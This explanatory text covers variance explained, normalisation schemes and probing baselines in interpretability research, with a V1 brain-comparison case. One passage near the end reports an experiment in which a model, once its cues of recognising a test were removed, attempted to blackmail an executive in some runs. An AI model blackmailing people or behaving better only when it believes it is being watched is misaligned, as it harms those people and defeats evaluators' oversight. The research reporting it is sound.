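Total variation is the sum of the squared distances between the actual values and their mean. Residual variation is the same sum with each value's prediction in place of the mean. Suppose the actual values are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5, so their total variation is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. If the predictions are 3, 4, 6 and 7, the residual variation is 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, and R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. For activations, each value is a list of thousands of numbers, and the formula uses the squared distance between two lists.

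The fraction of variance unexplained is 1 − R², here 0.1. It is often more useful for comparing two high R² scores, since raising R² from 0.98 to 0.99 halves it.

A predictor that always outputs the mean has an R² of 0. An ordinary least-squares fit with an intercept can't do worse than that on its training data, because always predicting the mean is one of the possible fits. It can do worse on held-out data. If a fitted model predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7 for new cases whose true values are 7, 6, 5 and 4, the residual variation is 30, the total variation is 5, and R² is −5. A negative R² means that the mean of the new data would have been a better guess than the model's predictions. Researchers shouldn't round it up to 0, because that would hide how badly the model failed.

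### Variation in activations and in behaviour

Variance explained (R²) can be computed for any quantity, so the claim that an SAE "explains 98% of the variance" is incomplete unless it names the quantity. R² for an SAE is usually computed on the model's activations. A researcher who wants to explain behaviour can instead compute it on the model's outputs, by running the model with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the activations and comparing the results with the original outputs.

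A direction can explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations without affecting its output. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions might have activations that vary along only two directions, independently of each other. Positions along direction A have a variance of 98 and reflect the length of the question, which is irrelevant to the answer. Positions along direction B have a variance of 2, and the model answers "yes" whenever the position is above zero, which happens half the time.

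The position along B determines the model's answer, and the table lists this position as the output. Keeping A and replacing B with its mean of zero removes only 2 of the 100 units of variance, but the model then gives the same answer to every question because B no longer varies. If a researcher keeps only B instead, 98 units are lost and none of the answers change.

| Direction kept | R² for activations | R² for output | Answers unchanged |
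|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 0.02 | 1 | 100% |

The difference comes from the weights that later layers apply to each direction. If the output is y = ua + vb, where a and b are the positions along A and B, the variance of y is 98u² + 2v². In the table, u is 0 and v is 1. With u = 1 and v = 7, each direction would account for half of the output variance (98 units each), although B would still account for only 2% of the variance in the activations.

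Keeping only one direction is a harsher test in a real model. Its layers usually rescale activations before using them, so deleting A would also magnify B. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by changing only a small part of the activation.

### High variance explained, few features found

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs with a high R² find the right directions. Since a real model's true directions are unknown, they began with artificial activations that they built from known directions.

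Each artificial activation had 100 numbers. The team drew 3,200 random directions to serve as the true features, and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active at a time, to match how the data was made. To measure recovery, they compared each true feature with the SAE's closest direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

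In the more realistic of the two versions, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, so that measure did not distinguish between them, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered only 7–9%.

The unequal frequencies partly explain this. The most common 8% of features supply more than half of the variation in these activations, and the rarer half supply less than 1%, so an SAE could miss all 1,600 of the rarer features and still have an R² of 0.99. But frequency can't be the only reason, because in the other version every feature was equally common and the same three types still explained about 67% of the variance while recovering almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only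 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so it was possible to recover them.

The team also trained eight SAEs on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, where a higher R² was a fair sign that one SAE had recovered more of the true features than another. Ranking them by R² gives almost the same order as ranking them by their average similarity to the true features, with just one neighbouring pair swapped. The absolute R² values were still misleading, since an SAE that explained 80% of the variance had an average similarity of only 0.32.

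### Partly random SAEs on real activations

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines in which part of the network stays random. In the "frozen decoder", the SAE's directions stay fixed at random values, so training can change only which inputs activate each one. In the "soft-frozen decoder", the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the "frozen encoder", the weights that help determine which inputs activate each direction stay random, while training adjusts the activation thresholds and the directions. If the standard scores measure how well SAEs find real features, ordinary SAEs should score much higher than these baselines.

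The abstract compares the baselines with ordinary SAEs on three measures besides R². Interpretability measures how accurately a language model predicts which texts activate a direction, given a description of that direction (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs). Sparse probing measures how well a single direction identifies a concept such as sentiment (0.69 against 0.72). Causal editing tests whether researchers can change one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there (0.73 against 0.72).

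According to the abstract, the baselines "match" ordinary SAEs, but no single baseline produced all these scores. Here are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
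| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract reports the frozen decoder's probing score and the soft-frozen decoder's editing score. Choosing the best baseline for each measure is a reasonable way to show that an SAE can do well on any one measure without much learning, but it would be misleading as evidence that a single partly random SAE is as good as an ordinary SAE in every respect.

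An appendix reports 30 comparisons across three layers of two models. Ordinary SAEs were significantly better on variance explained in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20, so "match" is too strong as a general description. But some of the baselines were very weak. One frozen encoder had an R² of −0.017, slightly worse than predicting the mean. Against the soft-frozen decoder alone, ordinary SAEs were significantly better on probing in two of six comparisons and on editing in none. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the non-significant results are inconclusive.

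The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds, because training can turn its directions a long way towards real features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the team raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31, variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so the freedom to turn can't account for most of that score.

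These experiments show that good scores on the usual measures don't establish that an SAE has found a model's real features, but they don't show that SAEs find none. The 7–9% figure comes from three of the four types of SAE on artificial data, so it isn't an estimate for any language model. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method. They recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure separately.

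### Low variance, large effect

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), working at Anthropic, looked for directions that represent words a model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly studies Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in an activation would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts, which removes effects that depend on one particular context. Combining the average with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. They then split activations into two parts: the closest approximation they could make by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, and the remainder. They call the set of possible sums the J-space.

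The J-space's share of the variance depends on what the team split.

| What they split | Directions used | Share in the J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activations | about 25 | never above 10% |
| Vectors for single concepts | 16 | median of 6–7% |
| Vectors for unspoken steps in reasoning | 25 | roughly 10–15% |

The figure for whole activations excludes the variance that the same number of random directions would explain. This correction is useful because 25 directions chosen from a very large set will explain some variance by chance.

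To find out what the small J-space part does, the team asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they replaced the item in its activations with another, such as soccer with rugby. When they swapped only the J-space parts of the two concept vectors, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped only the remainders, which hold about 93% of the variance, the new item was in the top five in 5% of trials.

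The team had rescaled all of these changes to the same size. In an unmodified concept vector, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part, so the experiment compares the effect of each part per unit of length, not their total effects. Another experiment partly fills this gap. The researchers inserted a concept into the activations and asked the model to report any injected thought. Remainders produced few reports even when the researchers made them several times stronger.

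Another experiment tested reasoning with prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To complete this one, a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 prompts of this kind, swapping the J-space parts produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainders did so in 28%. The 95% Wilson intervals, about 51% to 71% and 20% to 38%, don't overlap.

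The 28% success rate shows that the remainder matters too, but most of its effect passes through the J-space. The rate fell to 6% when the team held the relevant J-space positions at their original values, which stopped later layers from writing the new concept back in.

Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each token, across enough layers, brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero. Performance on translation, summarisation and analogies fell well below that of a smaller Claude model, while multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. This low-variance part of the activations was therefore essential for some behaviours and nearly irrelevant to others, so researchers reporting an intervention also need to name the behaviour they tested.

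### Evidence against the thesis

The paper's title refers to a theory from neuroscience in which a small part of the brain's information enters a "global workspace" that many other processes can read. The small share of variance does not count against the paper's thesis, because the workspace in this theory has limited capacity. Gurnee and colleagues also report several results that are less favourable to the thesis.

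If the J-space is a workspace, many different computations should be able to use the same direction. Researchers tested this by swapping one direction for another, such as France for China, in prompts about capitals, languages and continents. The swap gave the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number to 101 (53%). Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words may poorly approximate the ones the model uses. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

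Some computations also bypass the J-space. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it finds little of interest in roughly the first third of the layers. The team acknowledges that it may fail to pick up what those layers contain.

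*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses from outside experts invited by Anthropic. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the neuroscientific theory, call the finding a landmark and list limited capacity among the J-space's similarities to the human workspace. They also note that the J-space has roughly 25 active directions, while human working memory holds three or four items, though many of the 25 may be facets of one idea. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, consider the results highly significant but the case for a global workspace inconclusive. They argue that influencing many later computations is different from broadcasting information to every specialised part of a system, which the traditional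 theory requires.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, leaves the comparison with the brain to others. He is persuaded that models store intermediate steps in some kind of shared working memory, and that the J-space roughly approximates it. He and two junior researchers also tried to replicate the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced some results, including a weak effect of swaps on what the model reports and an effect on multilingual prompts. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says may have been because they made mistakes or because the model was weaker.

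The replication of two-step reasoning is the most relevant to the 61%. Nanda's group found that swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. An intermediate swap may therefore work only because the directions for, for example, France and Paris overlap, so that changing one partly changes the other. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and included too many such pairs. In Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found that intermediate swaps took effect at earlier layers than answer swaps, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which is hard to explain by overlap alone. The evidence for intermediate steps is therefore good for Claude but unsettled for Qwen.

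### Why a report needs both numbers

In the two-direction example, a direction's contribution to variation in the output is its variance multiplied by the square of its weight. Variance explained takes only the variance into account. An intervention provides information about the weight by showing how much the output changes when a researcher moves the activation by a known amount.

An intervention can also mislead when used alone. Suppose the model had a third direction, C, with a weight of 50, but its activations never varied along C. A researcher who pushed an activation along C could change the answer greatly, and might conclude that the model uses C to produce its answers. But measuring the variance along C would show that it is zero, so C explains none of the differences between the model's answers to real questions.

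Gurnee and colleagues estimate such weights. In the middle layers, the model's next processing step amplifies J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. In the simple linear example, a tenfold weight would multiply a direction's contribution by a hundred, so a small share of the variance could have a large effect. They caution that the measure is approximate because amplification in a real model depends on what else the activation contains.

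Researchers should therefore report variance explained alongside an intervention result, not in place of it. A reader needs to know how many directions they used, how much variance random directions would explain, and what happened when they changed the remainder as well. Interventions also need their own baselines, since the soft-frozen SAEs scored as well as ordinary ones on causal editing.

### Does a small share make a finding unimportant?

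A component that explains a small share of the variance can still have a large effect. The two-direction example proves that this is possible, and the 59% against 5% is strong evidence that it happens in a real model. A finding about 7% of the variance therefore shouldn't be dismissed just because the share is small.

Directions that explain little variance can also matter for safety. Gurnee and colleagues returned to the scenario in which an office assistant can blackmail an executive over an affair. They removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake" and "fictional", that indicated the model had recognised the scenario as artificial. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180. An evaluator who ignored these directions because they explained little variance could have overestimated how safely the model would behave outside a test. Nanda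 is more cautious, because removing the directions may mainly have stopped the model from writing that it was in a test, and what a model writes affects what it does next. The share of runs in which it wrote this fell from 71% to 3%. He still expects some real effect, but its size is uncertain.

The objection is much stronger against a claim of coverage. A team that has studied 7% of the variance in a concept vector hasn't explained everything the vector represents, however large the effects of its swaps. Similarly, an auditor who finds no signs of deception in the J-space hasn't checked everything the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might run without using the J-space, as the continuation of the Spanish passage did. The auditor couldn't rule that out from the J-space's share of the variance, because even if the share were 50%, there would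 be no sign of such a behaviour in the J-space.

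## Normalisation and the choice of zero and one

Variance explained is a relative score, with 0 for always predicting the mean and 1 for perfect predictions. Many other scores in interpretability and evaluation are relative in the same way, and share a general form:

normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A normalisation scheme sets a floor, the score a simple baseline reaches, and a ceiling, the score the best possible predictor could reach. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so a model that scores 70% has covered (70 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 60%, of the distance from guessing to a perfect score.

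The choice of zero can greatly change a relative figure. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, a paper on economic models, gives the example of a temperature that rises from 1°C to 11°C. The same rise is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin.

Researchers use "normalisation" for two operations. One is rescaling a finished score with the formula above. This rescaling can't change which of two models did better on a single task, and a reader who knows the floor and ceiling can undo it. The other is normalising the data before the analysis, for example by subtracting each unit's average activation, which changes the raw score in a way that a reader can't undo from the published figures and can change the order of the models.

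Rescaling can still change a ranking based on scores averaged over several tasks. Suppose model A scores 60% on a yes-or-no test and 75% on a four-option test, while model B scores 72% and 61%. A has the higher average, 67.5% against 66.5%. After correcting for guessing, A's scores become 20% and 67% and B's become 44% and 48%, so B has the higher average, 46% against 43%.

### Loss recovered

After inserting an SAE's reconstructions into a language model, researchers often measure how much worse the model predicts text. They use the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. "Loss recovered" rescales the loss so that 0 is the loss after an ablation and 1 is the loss of the original model.

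Here are some invented figures for one layer of a model.

| What replaces the activations | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 3.0 |
| The SAE's reconstructions | 3.3 |
| The mean activation, at every token | 4.5 |
| Zeros | 11.0 |

The SAE recovers (11.0 − 3.3)/(11.0 − 3.0), or 96%, of the loss with zeros as the floor, and (4.5 − 3.3)/(4.5 − 3.0), or 80%, with the mean as the floor.

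The first figure is higher because zero ablation raises the loss so much, to 11.0, which is about what a model would get by guessing at random among 60,000 tokens. Later layers never receive all zeros in normal use, so the ablation disrupts them as well as removing information. An SAE that had learned only the mean activation would score (11.0 − 4.5)/(11.0 − 3.0), or 81%, on the zero scale, even though the mean contains no information about the particular text.

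*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) raises the same objection to earlier work that used the zero scale. It proposes measuring how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. Inserting the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million directions into GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss on the zero scale, but the resulting loss was no better than that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

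The invented SAE could have the same problem. Suppose that, around this level, ten times more training compute lowers the loss by 0.3. A loss of 3.3 then corresponds to 10% of the original model's compute. The table compares this SAE with a better one that has a loss of 3.15.

| Scheme | Loss of 3.3 | Loss of 3.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, zeros as floor | 96% | 98% |
| Loss recovered, mean as floor | 80% | 90% |
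| Equivalent training compute | 10% | 32% |

The compute scale shows the improvement most clearly, because each further reduction in loss takes much more compute than the last. But calculating it requires a curve of loss against compute, which few people outside a company have for that company's models. A figure of 10% means only that two models have the same average loss, and they may do badly on different texts. A reader might wrongly take it to mean that the SAE captures a tenth of what GPT-4 knows.

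Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of floor. If a second SAE on the same layer gives a loss of 3.6, it increases the loss by twice as much as the first. Its unrecovered loss is 7.5% against 3.75% on the zero scale and 40% against 20% on the mean scale, a ratio of two in both cases.

Comparisons between layers or models are less reliable. Suppose another model also has an original loss of 3.0, and its loss is 3.2 with its SAE, 4.4 with the mean and 5.0 with zeros. Its SAE recovers 90% on the zero scale, worse than the first model's 96%, but 86% on the mean scale, better than the first model's 80%. Authors could therefore choose the scale that favours their own method while reporting every loss correctly.

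### Floors and ceilings for probes

A probe with an R² of 0.6 may show that a model has worked something out, or only that the answer was easy to guess from the input. To separate these cases, Garg asks researchers to name some simple information that a predictor could use without the computation in question. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from this simple information:

floor = 1 − (average variance of the target once the simple information is known) / (total variance of the target).

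The ceiling is the same quantity with the full input instead of the simple information. A model computes its activations from its input, so no probe on those activations can be expected to score above the ceiling, but a probe can score below the floor. Garg calls the gap between the floor and the ceiling the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers.

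Garg tested the method on small transformers, the kind of network that language models use, trained to combine the results of scientific studies. Each example has 32 studies of one effect. The transformer receives every study's estimate together with its sampling variance σᵢ², the amount of chance error to expect. It doesn't receive τ², which measures how much the true effect varies from study to study. The right weight for study i is

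wᵢ = 1/(σᵢ² + τ²),

so a model that weights the studies well has to infer τ² from how widely their estimates scatter.

The probe's target is the logarithm of the total weight. The sampling variances alone give the floor, and the variances and estimates together give the ceiling. Garg generated the data from known formulas and so could calculate both exactly, which is rarely possible for a real language model.

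Garg then tested the trained models on a different kind of data, in which chance error made up a median of 71% of a study's variance, compared with 31% in the training data. These are the results for the largest model.

| | Data like the training data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

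The ceiling fell from 0.82 on the first kind of data to 0.47 on the second, because the estimates contain less information about τ² when chance error dominates. A reader who saw only the first row would probably attribute the probe's lower score on unfamiliar data to a worse representation in the model. But the probe recovered (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01), or 78% of the headroom, on the first kind of data and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09), or 82%, on the second. These shares had standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.08 over five training runs, so the small increase isn't evidence of improvement.

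Headroom can also shrink because the floor rises, which happens when the target stops depending on the hidden quantity and a predictor no longer has to infer it. The shift also raised the floor, but only by 0.08, while the ceiling fell by 0.35.

Subtracting a floor without measuring a ceiling would have given the wrong answer here. Conditional probing, an established method, measures how much R² improves when a probe receives the activations in addition to the simple information. With linear probes, that gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which again looks like a damaged representation. But the largest gain any linear predictor could achieve also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the model's activations provided 95% of the possible gain both times.

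The model's prediction error rose twelvefold on the new data, so the steady share doesn't mean that the model handled the data well. Garg's figures imply that even the error of a predictor given τ² would have risen about sixfold, because the new data were harder. The model went from nearly matching that predictor to making twice its error. It may have used the information in its activations badly, or lacking the exact value of τ² may have increased its error more than before, and a probe can't distinguish these explanations.

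Floors also vary between datasets of the same kind. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for how precisely a gene's activity could be measured. In one dataset the probe's R² was 0.81, but a predictor using only how thoroughly each cell had been sampled reached 0.60. In another, the probe's R² was 0.57 and the floor was 0.13. The ceiling was 0.97 in both, so the probe covered 57% and 52% of the range between floor and ceiling, a much smaller difference than the one between the raw scores.

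### Four published claims about language models

Garg also applied floors to four well-known probing studies, three of language models and one of a small network trained on the board game Othello. The floors for the language models came from short sequences of letters or words in the input. The table gives R² for places and accuracy for everything else. The language-model rows use Llama-2-70B, except for the user attributes.

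| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
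| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −24% |

Garg couldn't estimate a ceiling for the language-model probes, because predicting a town's location from its name takes knowledge of geography that the probe's training examples don't contain. Garg therefore set the ceiling to 1, the highest possible score. If the true ceiling is lower, the positive shares in the table are too low. But a better predictor might find more clues in the wording, which would raise the floors and lower the shares. For both reasons, the percentages for language models are approximate. In Othello the true ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board.

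The claim that Llama-2 represents geography still holds for the world and the United States. Spelling alone predicts location surprisingly well, since many place names contain a state or come from a recognisable language, but the probes recovered most of what spelling could not predict. For New York City, the probe's score of 0.36 lies within the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and a smaller version of the model scored 0.22, below the floor. Many of the New York names contain a borough or a street number. Larger models may simply be better at using these clues, although the original study suggested that they may form a map of the city.

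The claim about truth directions still holds in its most demanding form. A text-only predictor trained on number comparisons did no better than chance on Spanish translations, while the published probes reached 0.97. That gap is much better evidence for the claim than a high score on the number comparisons themselves.

The Othello claim holds up if the probe uses different labels. A player captures discs by trapping them between two of their own, which flips the trapped discs to the other colour. The network receives only a list of moves, so it would need to track these flips to represent the board. Garg's floor uses who placed the disc on each square but ignores every flip. It labels 80% of squares correctly, so the 74% reached by the linear black-or-white probe is no evidence that the network tracks flips. But a linear probe that labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move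 or to the opponent reaches 99%. A more flexible probe also recovered 45% of the headroom for black and white, so the activations contain some of that information in a form a linear probe can't read.

How well the linear black-or-white probe appears to perform depends on how much information the floor includes. Garg reports three floors, each adding information to the previous one.

| What the floor's predictor knows | Floor (black or white) | Share recovered, black or white | Share recovered, mine or theirs |
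|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 33% | 96% |
| The same, plus the latest moves | 0.66 | 24% | 96% |
| The same, plus who placed a disc on the square and when | 0.80 | −30% | 92% |

With the weakest floor, an author could report that the black-or-white probe recovers a third of the headroom. The mine-or-theirs result barely changes with the floor, so readers have more reason to trust it. The 80% floor uses a more flexible predictor than the linear probe, which could make the comparison unfair. When Garg made the floor's predictor linear too, the floor dropped to 76%, which is still above the probe.

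It is still unclear whether Llama-2-Chat internally represents its user's attributes. Probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy, but word counts alone reached 92% to 98%. Language models had written the test conversations while playing users with those attributes, so the wording was bound to reveal them. Llama-2-Chat could still represent the attributes, but showing this would require conversations in which the text doesn't make them obvious.

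These results also show that the formula is unreliable when the headroom is small. The invented team's probe scored 98% on number comparisons, so it recovers a third of the headroom if the floor is 97% and minus a third if the floor is 98.5%. That 1.5-point difference is well within the uncertainty of most floors, yet it changes the result from a moderate success to a clear failure. In such cases, Garg recommends comparing the raw scores with the floor directly.

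A floor far below chance causes a different problem, because it can make a near-chance score look like a large recovery. Garg's text-only predictor was trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller. Every cue it had learned pointed to the wrong answer, so it scored 0. Llama-2-70B's probe scored 0.55 on the same test, barely better than guessing, but by the formula it would have recovered 55% of the headroom. Garg therefore doesn't apply the formula to such cases.

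### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

Normalising data before an analysis can do more damage than rescaling the result afterwards, because it can reverse a finding. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, documents a case from research that compares image-recognition networks with brain scans. Several studies had found that networks with random weights match the primary visual cortex (V1) about as well as trained networks, or better. If so, much of early vision might follow from a network's architecture, with little need for learning. Leutenegger had himself reported an advantage for untrained networks.

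The scans measure how strongly each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, responds to an image. For every pair of images, he calculated the difference between the two patterns of voxel responses as 1 minus their correlation. He did the same for the responses of the network's units, then correlated the two lists of differences. A network scored well if the pairs of images that produced similar responses in the brain also produced similar responses in the network. The untrained network scored 0.030 higher than the trained one, with a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.042.

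The result depended on a pattern shared by the brain's responses to all the images. Some voxels respond strongly to almost any image, and others respond weakly. This invented example has four voxels.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all images | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Image A | 9 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Image B | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The responses to A and B have a correlation of 0.83, which makes the images look similar. If the researcher first subtracts the average row, the correlation becomes −1, which makes them look as different as possible. This happens because A raises voxels 1 and 3 above their averages and lowers the other two, while B does the reverse.

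Leutenegger had tried to remove this shared profile in his earlier work by normalising each voxel over all 9,840 trials. But he analysed 720 images that each person had seen in a single session. Average responses in that session differed from those in the whole experiment, so a shared profile remained. The untrained network's advantage was +0.030 with normalisation over the whole experiment, +0.005 when he removed the session's own profile, and +0.100 without normalisation.

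He then turned to the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people had seen the same 515 images.

| Score of untrained network minus trained network | No normalisation | Over all trials | Within each session |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset, 3 people | +0.100 | +0.030 | +0.005 |
| Second dataset, 8 people | +0.116 | −0.012 | −0.012 |

Normalising over all trials worked in the second dataset because the images were spread over 30 sessions. The +0.116 is the most convincing result in the paper. Before downloading the unnormalised version of the dataset, Leutenegger recorded his prediction that the advantage would appear in it, and it appeared in all eight people.

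He thinks that when the shared profile is left in, the measured differences mostly reflect how strongly each image activates it. This affects the untrained network's list of differences more than the trained network's, which makes the untrained network's list look more like the brain's. Removing this component from both lists reduced the second dataset's +0.116 to −0.009. The first dataset's +0.100 fell only to +0.021, and he can't explain what remains.

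Leutenegger also predicted each voxel's responses from the network's units. The method fits a separate constant for every voxel, which absorbs the shared profile, so this kind of normalisation can't affect the result. The trained network performed better in both datasets at every level of image detail he tested.

### Failed predictions and a corrected claim

Leutenegger tested 88 predictions he had written down before running the analyses, and lists the 24 that failed. In a pilot, one person's data had favoured the untrained network under another measure of difference. He predicted at least five of the other seven people would show the same, but only one did. He had also expected the untrained network to be better at matching how strongly the brain responded to each image. The two networks did about equally well, so he rejected that explanation of the advantage.

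The 64 successful predictions are not 64 independent confirmations. He set the thresholds himself, wrote many of the predictions after seeing earlier results, and included some that only checked the arithmetic. He kept the plan in his own files instead of a public registry, and he already knew part of the results when he ran the main analysis. The list is still useful because it shows which parts of the explanation held up and which he had to give up.

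He concludes that his earlier claim resulted from the normalisation, and has revised the preprints that made it. A correction like this is more credible than a claim that helps its author. But he tested one small network of his own and six standard ones, so he hasn't shown that the normalisation explains the other groups' results. His paper and Garg's are single-author preprints, and other researchers should reproduce the exact figures before anyone relies on them.

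### The noise ceiling

Brain data have a limit that Garg's ceiling doesn't capture. A person who sees the same image twice responds slightly differently each time, so even a perfect model of the repeatable response couldn't predict either measurement exactly. The noise ceiling is the score this perfect model would get. If two sets of measurements for the same images have a correlation of 0.25, and their errors are independent and equally large, a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation of √0.25, or 0.5, with either set. A model that scores 0.4, which looks low on its own, would reach 80% of the noise ceiling.

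Garg's ceiling depends on how much the input reveals about the target, while a noise ceiling depends on how consistently researchers can measure the target. Benchmarks have something like a noise ceiling too. If 4% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model would score about 96%.

Leutenegger estimated a lower bound on the noise ceiling from how well one person's data agree with other people's. For the second dataset, with responses averaged over three viewings, the bound was 0.516, and both networks reached 10% to 15% of it. For the first dataset, the bound was 0.051. An advantage of 0.030 is more than half of that, though with data from three people he couldn't say how close the networks were to the true ceiling.

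He also tried a much simpler predictor that used only the brightness and contrast in different parts of each image. In the second dataset, its predictions had a typical correlation of 0.417 with the V1 responses, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. If this predictor were the floor, both networks would have a negative share of the headroom. Comparing the two networks therefore gives only weak evidence about what learning adds to a model of V1, whichever network scores higher.

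### Choosing one scheme or reporting several

A reader who sees that an SAE recovers 96%, 80% or 10% of a model's performance, depending on the normalisation, may well conclude that the figures are meaningless. Using several schemes also gives authors more numbers to choose from when they write the abstract. These are good reasons to lead with one scheme and to choose it before seeing the results. For benchmarks that rank models by how well they match the brain, Leutenegger similarly recommends keeping one fixed procedure for the official score and adding checks under other normalisations for the leading models.

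The question often determines the normalisation scheme. Calculating how much a gas expands at constant pressure as it warms from 1°C to 11°C requires the percentage change in Kelvin, because the gas's volume is proportional to its temperature above absolute zero. It expands by 3.6%, and the Celsius percentage is irrelevant. Testing whether an Othello network tracks flips requires a floor that includes everything except flips. For an SAE, the mean is the right floor for measuring how much information about the particular text the reconstructions preserve. A company that wants to run its model with the SAE inserted would care more about the unnormalised loss increase of 0.3.

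The brain comparison is harder to settle. Leutenegger recommends normalising within sessions, but accepts that a benchmark may have reasons to keep the average profile, since one might expect a complete model of V1 to predict which voxels respond strongly to every image. A researcher who wants to know how the brain distinguishes one image from another should remove the average profile. The same two networks could therefore rank differently depending on whether the profile is kept, and both rankings could be correct for the question being asked.

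When the question doesn't determine which normalisation to use, Gao offers a useful test. A conclusion doesn't depend on the normalisation if it stays the same under every scheme that the model and its assumptions allow. A rise of 10°C is twice a rise of 5°C in Celsius, Fahrenheit and Kelvin, so that statement passes. The claim that one SAE does twice as much damage as another on the same layer passes for the same reason. "A 1,000% increase" in temperature fails because the percentage changes with the scale.

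If a conclusion fails the test, readers need to see the alternatives. Instead of printing every percentage, a paper can give the raw score and the reference points, and readers can calculate the rest. For the invented SAE, it would report that the loss is 3.3 with the reconstructions, 3.0 in the original model, 4.5 with the mean activation and 11.0 with zeros.

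## When defensible analyses disagree

A confidence interval doesn't show how much a result might change if another competent researcher analysed the same data differently. The result of Leutenegger's comparison of trained and untrained networks reversed when the normalisation changed, and an interval around any one of his results wouldn't have shown this.

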